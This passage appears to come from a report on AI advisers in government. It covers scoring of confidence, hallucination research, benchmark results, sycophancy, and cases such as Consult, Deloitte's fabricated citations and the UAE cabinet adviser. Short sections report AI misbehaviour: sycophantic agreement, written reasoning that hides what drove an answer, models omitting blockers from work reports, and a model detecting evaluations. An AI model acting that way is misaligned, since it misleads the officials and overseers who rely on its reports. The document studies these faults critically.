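Finally, politicians hold strong views about policy, unlike people answering questions about film costumes. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians evidence about public services. The politicians interpreted it in line with their existing attitudes, and those attitudes influenced them more when they received more evidence. This resembles selective adherence, with political beliefs in place of ethnic stereotypes. It suggests that ministers may be more likely to follow an AI adviser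 only when it agrees with them than to obey it whatever it says. They can also reword a question until they get the answer they want. Most of the experiments on machine advice fixed the advice beforehand, so they cannot show how often people would do this.

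## What tests of AI systems show about their advice

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. People in that position depend on the system being right or indicating when it might be wrong. Researchers can test an AI adviser for both before officials use it.

### Scoring stated confidence

The weighted interval score, which analysts used for epidemic forecasts, suits quantities such as a week's deaths. For claims that turn out either true or false, they use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

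Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better.

Suppose an adviser makes ten claims, of which seven prove true. If the adviser says "90%" every time, each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Saying "70%" every time gives (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21, which is better because lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and always says "50%" also scores 0.25, so saying "90%" every time cancels out the benefit of being right most of the time.

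Advisers can improve further if they know which of their claims are shaky. An adviser might say "90%" for half the claims and be right nine times in ten, and say "50%" for the rest and be right half the time. This adviser is also right 7 times in 10 overall, but scores 0.17. Unlike a uniform "70%", these estimates would show a minister where to look for more evidence.

Ten claims are too few to judge an adviser. An adviser whose claims are 90% reliable would still get three or more out of ten wrong about 7% of the time. The chance of the same adviser getting 12 or more wrong out of 40 is less than one in a thousand. Governments rarely make decisions as large as a lockdown, so an adviser's record has to come mostly from claims about smaller matters.

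### Why models guess

LLMs sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents, but no pattern connects people with their birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of all those birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every document was accurate.

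In the second stage, developers measure the model's progress with standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

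Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs 3 points and p is the probability of being right, then:

expected score from answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 75%. The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and 90% if it loses 9.

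The same team tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 questions about obscure facts. The table shows average scores with a penalty of 1. For the last column, each model answered every question twice and submitted an answer only if it judged the two consistent.

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with consistency check |
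|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Both changes helped every model. But on an ordinary test with no penalty, the consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer seeking a high ranking would have left the check out.

Telling a model the penalty for errors was only a partial remedy. At a stated penalty of 3, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. An official who adds "only answer if you are sure" to a question should expect some improvement, but not reliable advice.

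Human ratings, as well as benchmarks, contribute to hallucinations. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical argument that every LLM must hallucinate on some possible inputs. OpenAI, where several of Kalai's team worked, argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both positions can be true if a model avoids errors by declining so often that it becomes less useful. OpenAI shares responsibility with benchmark designers because it decides how to train its own models.

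### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. This "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or did not answer.

The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for the share of questions answered correctly.

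Knowing more and guessing less are therefore separate qualities, and the better model depends on the cost of an error. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Applying different penalties to these figures reverses the ranking:

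| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Neither model was told about these penalties, and Fable might have guessed less often if it had been. Still, a department that picks an adviser by accuracy alone would choose the model that makes more than four times as many errors as the other.

Developers seem able to reduce guessing quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a hard question than a right one. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed 88% of the time. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall to 4% or 11%. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions now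 makes up 10% of a model's score in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, and not guessing makes up another 5%.

Officials can reduce errors by letting a model search official documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Forecasting against people

Researchers have also compared LLMs with skilled human forecasters at estimating the probability of future events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In its October 2025 results, the best LLM, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 after adjustment for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored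 0.081. The gap is roughly the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is right 89% of the time and one who is right 91% of the time.

The institute extended the trend and estimated that LLMs would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.5 in most respects, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how they compare now.

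Tournaments in 2025 had similar results. An AI system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site. In the first half of the year, a team of professional forecasters beat AI systems in separate contests run by Metaculus.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The question format may explain some of the difference, because it is easier to choose between listed options, which ministers' questions rarely include, than to judge an answer one has just written.

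LLMs have also shown a bias towards "yes". In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 LLMs on 31 questions and compared them with those of 925 people. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the models' average forecast was above 50% even though the outcomes split almost evenly between yes and no. Those models are now old, but an official can easily test a new one for the same fault by asking it in one conversation how likely a policy is to meet its target and in another how likely it is to miss it. If the answers are 70% and 50%, at least one is too high, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

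Even if a model beat every superforecaster, that would show only part of the ability a minister needs from it. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, whereas the June 2021 decision depended on what would happen under each of two policies. Only one policy could be carried out, so only the forecast for that policy could be scored against what happened.

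### Romanian bills

A few researchers have tested LLMs on material closer to government work. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the text of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official explanatory memorandum for each. Another LLM then scored each memorandum from 1 to 5 on how close it was to the real one.

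Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. The models did best on procedural amendments and on laws that implement European Union directives, which tend to have standard justifications. They did worst on bills with a particular political history, such as one that reserved funds for a specific religious institution. For these bills, they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the case.

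Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's models, scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right. Its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call competent writing that hides such mistakes a "competence trap", because a reader who sees the right structure and vocabulary has less reason to check the details.

The scores are probably too high for all the models. The judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to give higher scores to longer texts, which the top three models wrote. The official memoranda are public, so some may have been in the training data. They are also a questionable standard for judging advice, since governments write them to justify bills. Reproducing one perfectly would show that a model could predict the government's case, but a legislator might want to know what was wrong with that case.

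### Dutch municipal work

Amsterdam's city government helped develop a set of tests for choosing LLMs. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) applied the tests to more than 30 models in *From Values to Benchmarks*. The researchers first asked nine of the city's experts what mattered to them. The experts said it was acceptable for a model to fail to answer as long as it was open about its limits, so the researchers decided to measure honesty separately from factual accuracy.

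The honesty test uses 530 Dutch prompts that a model could not or should not answer directly. For example, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information or require up-to-date knowledge. Various LLMs generated the prompts, and people then checked, filtered and corrected them. The honesty score is the share of prompts for which the model acknowledged the problem.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Honesty |
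|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model tested but scored lowest for honesty. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had one of the better honesty scores, 0.43, but still missed the problem more than half the time. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the newer models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it to the minimum, which may have hurt GPT-5's results in particular. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

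Interviews with 18 of the city's staff may matter as much as the scores. Even technical staff struggled to say what a benchmark result meant for their own work, and some admitted that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model. A survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot found that they cared most about quality and factual accuracy. GPT-5 would have looked attractive on those criteria, and nobody would have known its honesty score unless someone had decided to measure it.

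### Questions about UK public services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, worked with American researchers on a larger test. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to generate 22,066 questions and answers from pages on the UK government's website, gov.uk. The questions imitate what the public might ask about benefits, tax or immigration. The researchers then ran seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

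To score an answer, they split it into separate claims and checked each against the official answer. Suppose the official answer contains eight facts, and a model makes ten claims, of which the official answer supports six. Its precision is 6/10 and its coverage is 6/8. The score combines them:

2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67

Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. Without examples to imitate, the models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions. The true rate may be lower, because the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one answer in 150 as a refusal.

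In one of the poor answers the Open Data Institute cites, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In another, Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland. Each mistake could lose someone money or time, and neither answer included any sign that it might be wrong.

The scores are less certain than they look. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, although its answers contained about 17 more claims than the official answers. Unsupported extra claims should have lowered its score, so the LLM that judged the answers may have accepted claims too easily or given credit for repetition. That LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, was itself one of the models tested. An LLM also wrote the official answers, and people checked only a sample of 100 pairs.

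Press coverage simplified the findings, as it had with the pandemic models. The ODI called the models "generally accurate" but inconsistent. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* opens with the claim that popular LLMs cannot provide reliable information about key services. Both descriptions are defensible, because an adviser that is usually right is still unreliable if it is occasionally badly wrong without warning.

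### Sycophancy and the second opinion

One cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user only asked whether they were sure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality.

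Sycophancy matters when a minister who already favours a plan asks an AI system for a second opinion. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being right, and an independent adviser judges such plans correctly 80% of the time. A sycophantic adviser would usually agree with the minister whether or not the plan was right.

| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees if the plan is right | 80% | 95% |
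| Agrees if the plan is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Chance the plan is right, if the adviser agrees | 86% | 64% |
| Chance the plan is right, if the adviser objects | 27% | 27% |

The minister should become much more confident if the independent adviser agrees, but hardly more confident if the sycophantic one does. An objection is equally informative from either, but when the plan is wrong, the sycophantic adviser objects only 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the independent one. A minister who treats both kinds of agreement alike may go ahead with more confidence than the advice justifies.

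Asking a model to criticise the plan doesn't fully solve this, because it will usually produce criticisms of good plans as well as bad ones. A better test is to have two officials ask the same question separately, one as a supporter of the plan and the other as an opponent. If the model agrees with both, it was fitting its answer to the user. Most benchmarks can't detect this because their questions don't indicate which answer the user wants.

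### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a minister cannot rely on it as a record of how the system reached its advice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had suggested a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument about the subject but no mention of the hint.

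The study tested models from early 2025, and the rates varied with the model and the kind of hint. Written reasoning also tends to be more informative when a model can solve a problem only by working through the steps. But the study shows why an official cannot conclude that the minister's known preference had no influence on a model's advice just because the model's reasoning never mentions it.

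An AI model can also leave something important out of its report on finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, has a section on "blocker deception". In two of the company's tests, the new models left out problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model could not open the latest hospital figures and wrote a memo to a minister without them, the minister would need to know that more than anything else in the memo.

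The reasoning is still useful to officials because they can check its sums, sources and logic, whether or not it shows what drove the answer. To find out what drove the answer, they have to change one detail in the question and ask again. If a model recommends delay because hospitals are nearly full, the advice, or at least the reasons for it, should change when officials describe the hospitals as half empty. If the advice changes only when they change the minister's stated preference, the argument about hospitals did not decide it.

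### Questions without an answer key

All these tests compare an answer with something, such as a known fact, an event or an official text. There is no such reference for whether England should have reopened in June 2021, because the answer depends partly on how much illness is worth accepting in exchange for more freedom. Two sensible advisers could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether to reopen. Experts can grade the advice instead, but their grades will reflect their values as well as the quality of the analysis.

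Evaluators can score parts of such advice. A memo on reopening might give an 80% probability that hospital admissions will pass 1,000 a day by mid-August, or a 90% probability that the next official estimate of vaccine effectiveness will exceed a certain level. Scoring dozens of these claims would show whether the adviser was calibrated on the facts, but not whether it weighed them well.

Other outcomes take too long to be useful for testing. The effects of a pension reform or a change to the school curriculum may not appear for ten years or more, and by then many other things will have changed. Researchers could test a model on past policies, but its training data probably includes the results. Corrected hospital figures caused a similar leak in tests of Google's AI-written epidemic models, making the models look better than they were.

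A test may also fail to represent normal use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully in a test than in a ministry, its score will be too favourable, and the test alone cannot show by how much.

A minister can judge a human adviser's record by asking how their advice of ten years ago turned out. But AI companies replace their leading models every few months. By the time anyone can judge a model's advice on a slow-moving policy, the department will have been using its successors for years, and the newer models' training may have changed the tendencies that made the old advice good or bad.

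## AI advice already in use by governments

Officials in many countries already use LLMs to summarise documents and draft papers, and a few ministers ask LLMs for advice. Mistakes in advice are harder to catch than mistakes in a summary, because officials can check a summary against the original documents but have nothing similar for advice.

### Summaries: what the public told the government

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, proposes an editable list of common themes for each question. An LLM then labels every response with the themes it raises. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Six Scottish reviewers checked all the labels and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult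 scored 0.76 out of 1 on the formula the Open Data Institute used for chatbot answers.

Makinson and colleagues concluded that the corrections had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. The press release, the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, promised "nearly identical results". But in the question that the evaluators chose as an illustration, the corrections changed which theme came first:

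| Number of responses | Theme A | Theme B | Theme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult's labels | 318 | 277 | 109 |
| After the reviewers' corrections | 250 | 329 | 142 |

No theme in that question moved more than one place. In four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

Consult was worse at identifying gaps in its list of themes. It applied the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, but others marked points that no theme covered. Such points matter because departments consult the public partly to hear arguments they have not thought of. The reviewers later felt that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. They advised other departments to trust the AI's themes more and change them less.

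Consult's score of 0.76 is probably too high, because the reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own. But two people in an earlier test scored only 0.81 against each other, so a perfect match is not a realistic expectation.

Half of the checks took 23 seconds or less, but the responses that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged only 48 words. Officials can't take the same care with very large consultations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a review of the water industry for which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours on checks, an average of 1.6 seconds per response. At 23 seconds each, they could have read about 3,400 responses, or 7%. A random sample of that size would give a good estimate of the error rate, but it would have about an even chance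 of missing an argument that only ten people had made.

Accountability for Consult is fairly clear. The government announces its use, officials check at least some of the results, and the department running the consultation answers for the conclusions. The Incubator for AI had tested Consult on 26 live consultations by summer 2026 and published evaluations of three, according to its *Building better government*. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that AI also makes it easy to flood a consultation. If campaigners generate thousands of plausible responses, an accurate count of themes will still misrepresent public opinion.

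### Drafts: from a speech to a safety rule

Redbox, another of the Incubator's tools, let British civil servants use several companies' LLMs to summarise papers, redraft text and prepare briefings. More than 6,000 people used it before the Incubator retired it in 2025, as departments adopted commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, had published an official record of how it worked. Users were responsible for checking Redbox's answers. The Incubator's head of AI engineering, as senior owner, was accountable for the software but not for what officials did with it.

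Redbox kept chats for only 30 days, and even administrators could not read them. These limits protected confidential drafts, but an inquiry like Hallett's, held years later, would find only what officials happened to save elsewhere.

Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary debates, helps officials find what MPs have said about a subject before a minister faces those MPs. It reached the Cabinet Office and No 10 in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes a ministerial letter that lists Parlex among the pilots the government had closed. The Incubator was still advertising over 700 active users that summer, however. Its page mentions published evaluations of Consult but none of Parlex or Redbox.

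Some departments still build their own tools. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes a successor to Redbox that includes a "Submissions Checker". Submissions are the papers in which British officials ask ministers for a decision, so this tool works on the final text that a minister reads.

Drafting help can also come from outside any official system. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a speech to the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make it "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd (2026) in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. Downing Street replied that the aide had only wanted feedback on a finished draft, but did not say who wrote the draft. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports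 that, according to Downing Street, nobody used the suggestions. Little was at stake in a party speech, but without the photograph the public would not have known that AI was involved, and it has only Downing Street's account of how limited the AI's role was.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff, that the US Department of Transportation intended to write federal regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter reportedly estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He told colleagues that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a complete draft no more than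 30 days.

Gemini's sample at the demonstration looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter was not worried about errors, expecting staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, since the president returned to office. Omissions are also harder to catch by proofreading. A lawyer can spot a wrong citation in a draft, but will notice a missing safety requirement only if they already know it should be there.

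The department had used AI to draft at least one aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Its rules are subject to checks that don't apply to a Downing Street speech. People can comment on most proposed rules, and judges can strike down a badly reasoned one, but neither check requires the department to say which sentences Gemini wrote.

### Second opinions: analysis for ministers

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a second opinion on policy. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes two of his typical questions: "What have others done?" and "should we think the complete opposite?" His staff could check the answer to the first question against other countries' records. The second is a sensible way to look for objections, though models also produce objections to good plans.

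Kristersson was still answerable to parliament for his decisions, and he was unusually open about using AI. But he described his use only in general terms, so nobody outside his office can tell which decisions it affected. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, argued that governments should replace consumer chatbots with specialised systems that keep an audit trail. Tavares runs a company that sells AI analysis of policy, so has an interest in that conclusion, but the lack of a record is a real weakness.

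Attempts to obtain such records have mostly failed. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in an interview that he often used chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think, and ask again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister, which is consistent with the interview only if using them to think about his work does not count as official use.

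In the UK, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT while technology secretary, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

The prompt can change an LLM's advice. AlgorithmWatch gave an LLM two emails asking what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from that of a centre-right politician who worried about their cost. The model's answer was that the evidence favoured strong regulation in the first case and caution in the second, each time with "medium" confidence. A minister who saw only one of the answers would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed. The emails differed in their arguments as well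 as their senders, so the test cannot show which of these differences the model responded to, and similar changes often made no difference in AlgorithmWatch's other tests.

The most serious allegation about AI advice remains unproven. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs that, for many countries, came from a simple calculation:

tariff rate = ½ × (US trade deficit with the country ÷ US imports from it)

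If Americans bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the rate would be 30%. Critics noticed that when asked for an easy way to balance trade, several chatbots suggested much the same formula, with warnings that it was too crude. But officials could have thought of such a simple formula themselves, and AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove they got it from a chatbot.

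### Recommendations: an adviser in the cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given AI the most formal role. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* sets out a plan for a "National Artificial Intelligence System" to become an advisory member of the cabinet and of every federal board from January 2026, analysing decisions in real time and giving technical advice. In September 2026 the government launched a Cabinet AI Adviser, which TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* describes as a way to speed up the study and implementation of projects.

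This adviser's existence is public, which is an improvement on private use of a chatbot. But the announcements do not specify who checks its advice, whether ministers must give reasons for rejecting it, or whether anyone outside the government will see it. The UAE's national assembly is mainly consultative, so it can do little to hold ministers to account for advice they followed.

The UAE also wants AI to help write laws. Its cabinet has set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run a system that, according to the Dubai Media Office, will speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. A government white paper from January 2026 is more cautious. Its principles, summarised in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, include human oversight and putting clear, coherent law ahead of "faster law". The system would also track each new law's effects against defined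 measures, so officials could see whether it had worked. That would be valuable if the government published the results, including the bad ones. In December 2026, The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* reported a decree-law that requires people to review AI recommendations and bars AI from taking over an authority's decisions.

Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is better known but less relevant here because its announced task is to assess bids for public contracts, not to advise on policy.

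### Invented facts in official documents

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The department accepted and published the report without noticing that it cited nonexistent academic works and attributed a made-up quotation to a judge. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, found the errors. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. It kept its recommendations and did not confirm that the AI had caused the errors.

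In May 2025, a report by a White House commission on children's health cited several studies that don't exist. The news site NOTUS found the false citations, and others found traces of OpenAI's software in the reference links. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report, and nobody is publicly known to have lost their job over it.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, faced heavier consequences. In autumn 2025 his force supplied the intelligence behind a decision to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in Birmingham. The force's dossier mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Guildford told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI, then wrote in January 2026 to correct this, explaining that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot. The police inspectorate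 found that the force had also overstated other evidence. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

Copilot's error was no worse than Deloitte's, but Guildford faced heavier consequences because MPs could summon him by name, question him twice and compare his answers, as a forum does in Bovens's definition. Inspectors could also examine the force's evidence. Deloitte answered mainly to its client under a contract, and the client had an interest in settling the matter quietly.

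All three errors were easy to prove once somebody looked, since a reader can search for a book or a football match. If an LLM gives too much weight to one side of an argument or leaves out the best objection, a reader has nothing to look up, so most known mistakes are ones that a search can expose.

AI has also caught errors. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia used AI to build a tool for checking legislation. The tool flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then suggested that parliament use such tools itself. This use of AI is relatively safe because a lawyer can confirm the mistake by reading the clause, without trusting the tool.

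### How common is it?

Many of these cases became public through a passenger's photograph, leaked meeting notes or an observant academic. Others did so because a politician mentioned regularly using AI or a government wanted publicity. Careful use and unnoticed mistakes rarely make news, so these cases show what can happen but not how common good or bad use is.

Surveys are better evidence of how many officials use AI. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Jonathan Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 British professionals in health, education, social care and emergency services. They found that 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. Only about a third of users felt their employer had given them clear guidance. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and few respondents advised ministers. AlgorithmWatch cites more recent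 research by Tangi and colleagues, who found that undocumented use by public officials was already widespread.

The UK government has also surveyed staff during trials of Copilot. It reports that users in a cross-government trial saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that the saving was 19 minutes at the Department for Work and Pensions, where 3,549 staff took part, and that 73% reported better work. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most of them saved some time, but that evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity.

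Much of this evidence is self-reported. In the last of these trials, only 32% of participants completed the diary that was the evaluators' main source, although the Department for Business and Trade judged the responses broadly representative. Time saved is also a poor measure of the quality of advice. An official who drafts a submission in half the time would report the same saving whether they used the spare time to test its argument or had skipped reading that would have exposed a flaw.

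### Hurricanes: where people and AI face the same test

The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the country's official storm forecasts, has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The center ranks it among its best tools. The center's forecasters still decide what to publish, and they sign the discussion explaining each forecast.

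Forecasters predict a storm's position up to five days ahead and update the forecast every six hours. Afterwards, analysts work out the storm's actual path and measure how far each forecast was from it. If the official five-day forecast was off by 300 km and the AI's by 210 km, the AI's error was 30% smaller. A storm that lasts ten days provides about 20 five-day comparisons, but they are not independent, because misjudging one weather system can spoil several forecasts in a row.

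*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts for that season's storms. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well. These figures cover only part of one season, but forecasters can use them to decide where to rely on the model more. A forecaster who overrules the model will also soon learn whether that was wise.

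Advice on a question such as whether to lift restrictions lacks most of what makes this possible:

| | Hurricane track forecast | Advice on lifting restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcome is known | Within five days | After months or years |
| Measure of error | Distance from the storm's true position | Partly a matter of values |
| Effect of the advice on the outcome | None: the storm does not react | Ministers and the public may both react |
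| Number of cases | Many in a season | Very few |
| Comparing the AI with people | Both predict the same storm | Only one policy goes ahead |

The CDC's flu forecasts are closer to the left-hand column, which is why the agency could judge an AI-written model before publishing the results under its own name. Even for hurricanes, the scores cover only the forecast. A county official still has to decide whether to evacuate thousands of people when the storm might turn away, and then has to defend that decision.

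## Rules that already govern models and AI in government

Governments already have rules for calculations that decision-makers cannot check, and several followed an expensive mistake. The rules were mostly written for spreadsheets, bank models or automated decisions about individuals, so it is often unclear whether they cover a memo that an LLM writes for a minister.

### The rail franchise and the Aqua Book

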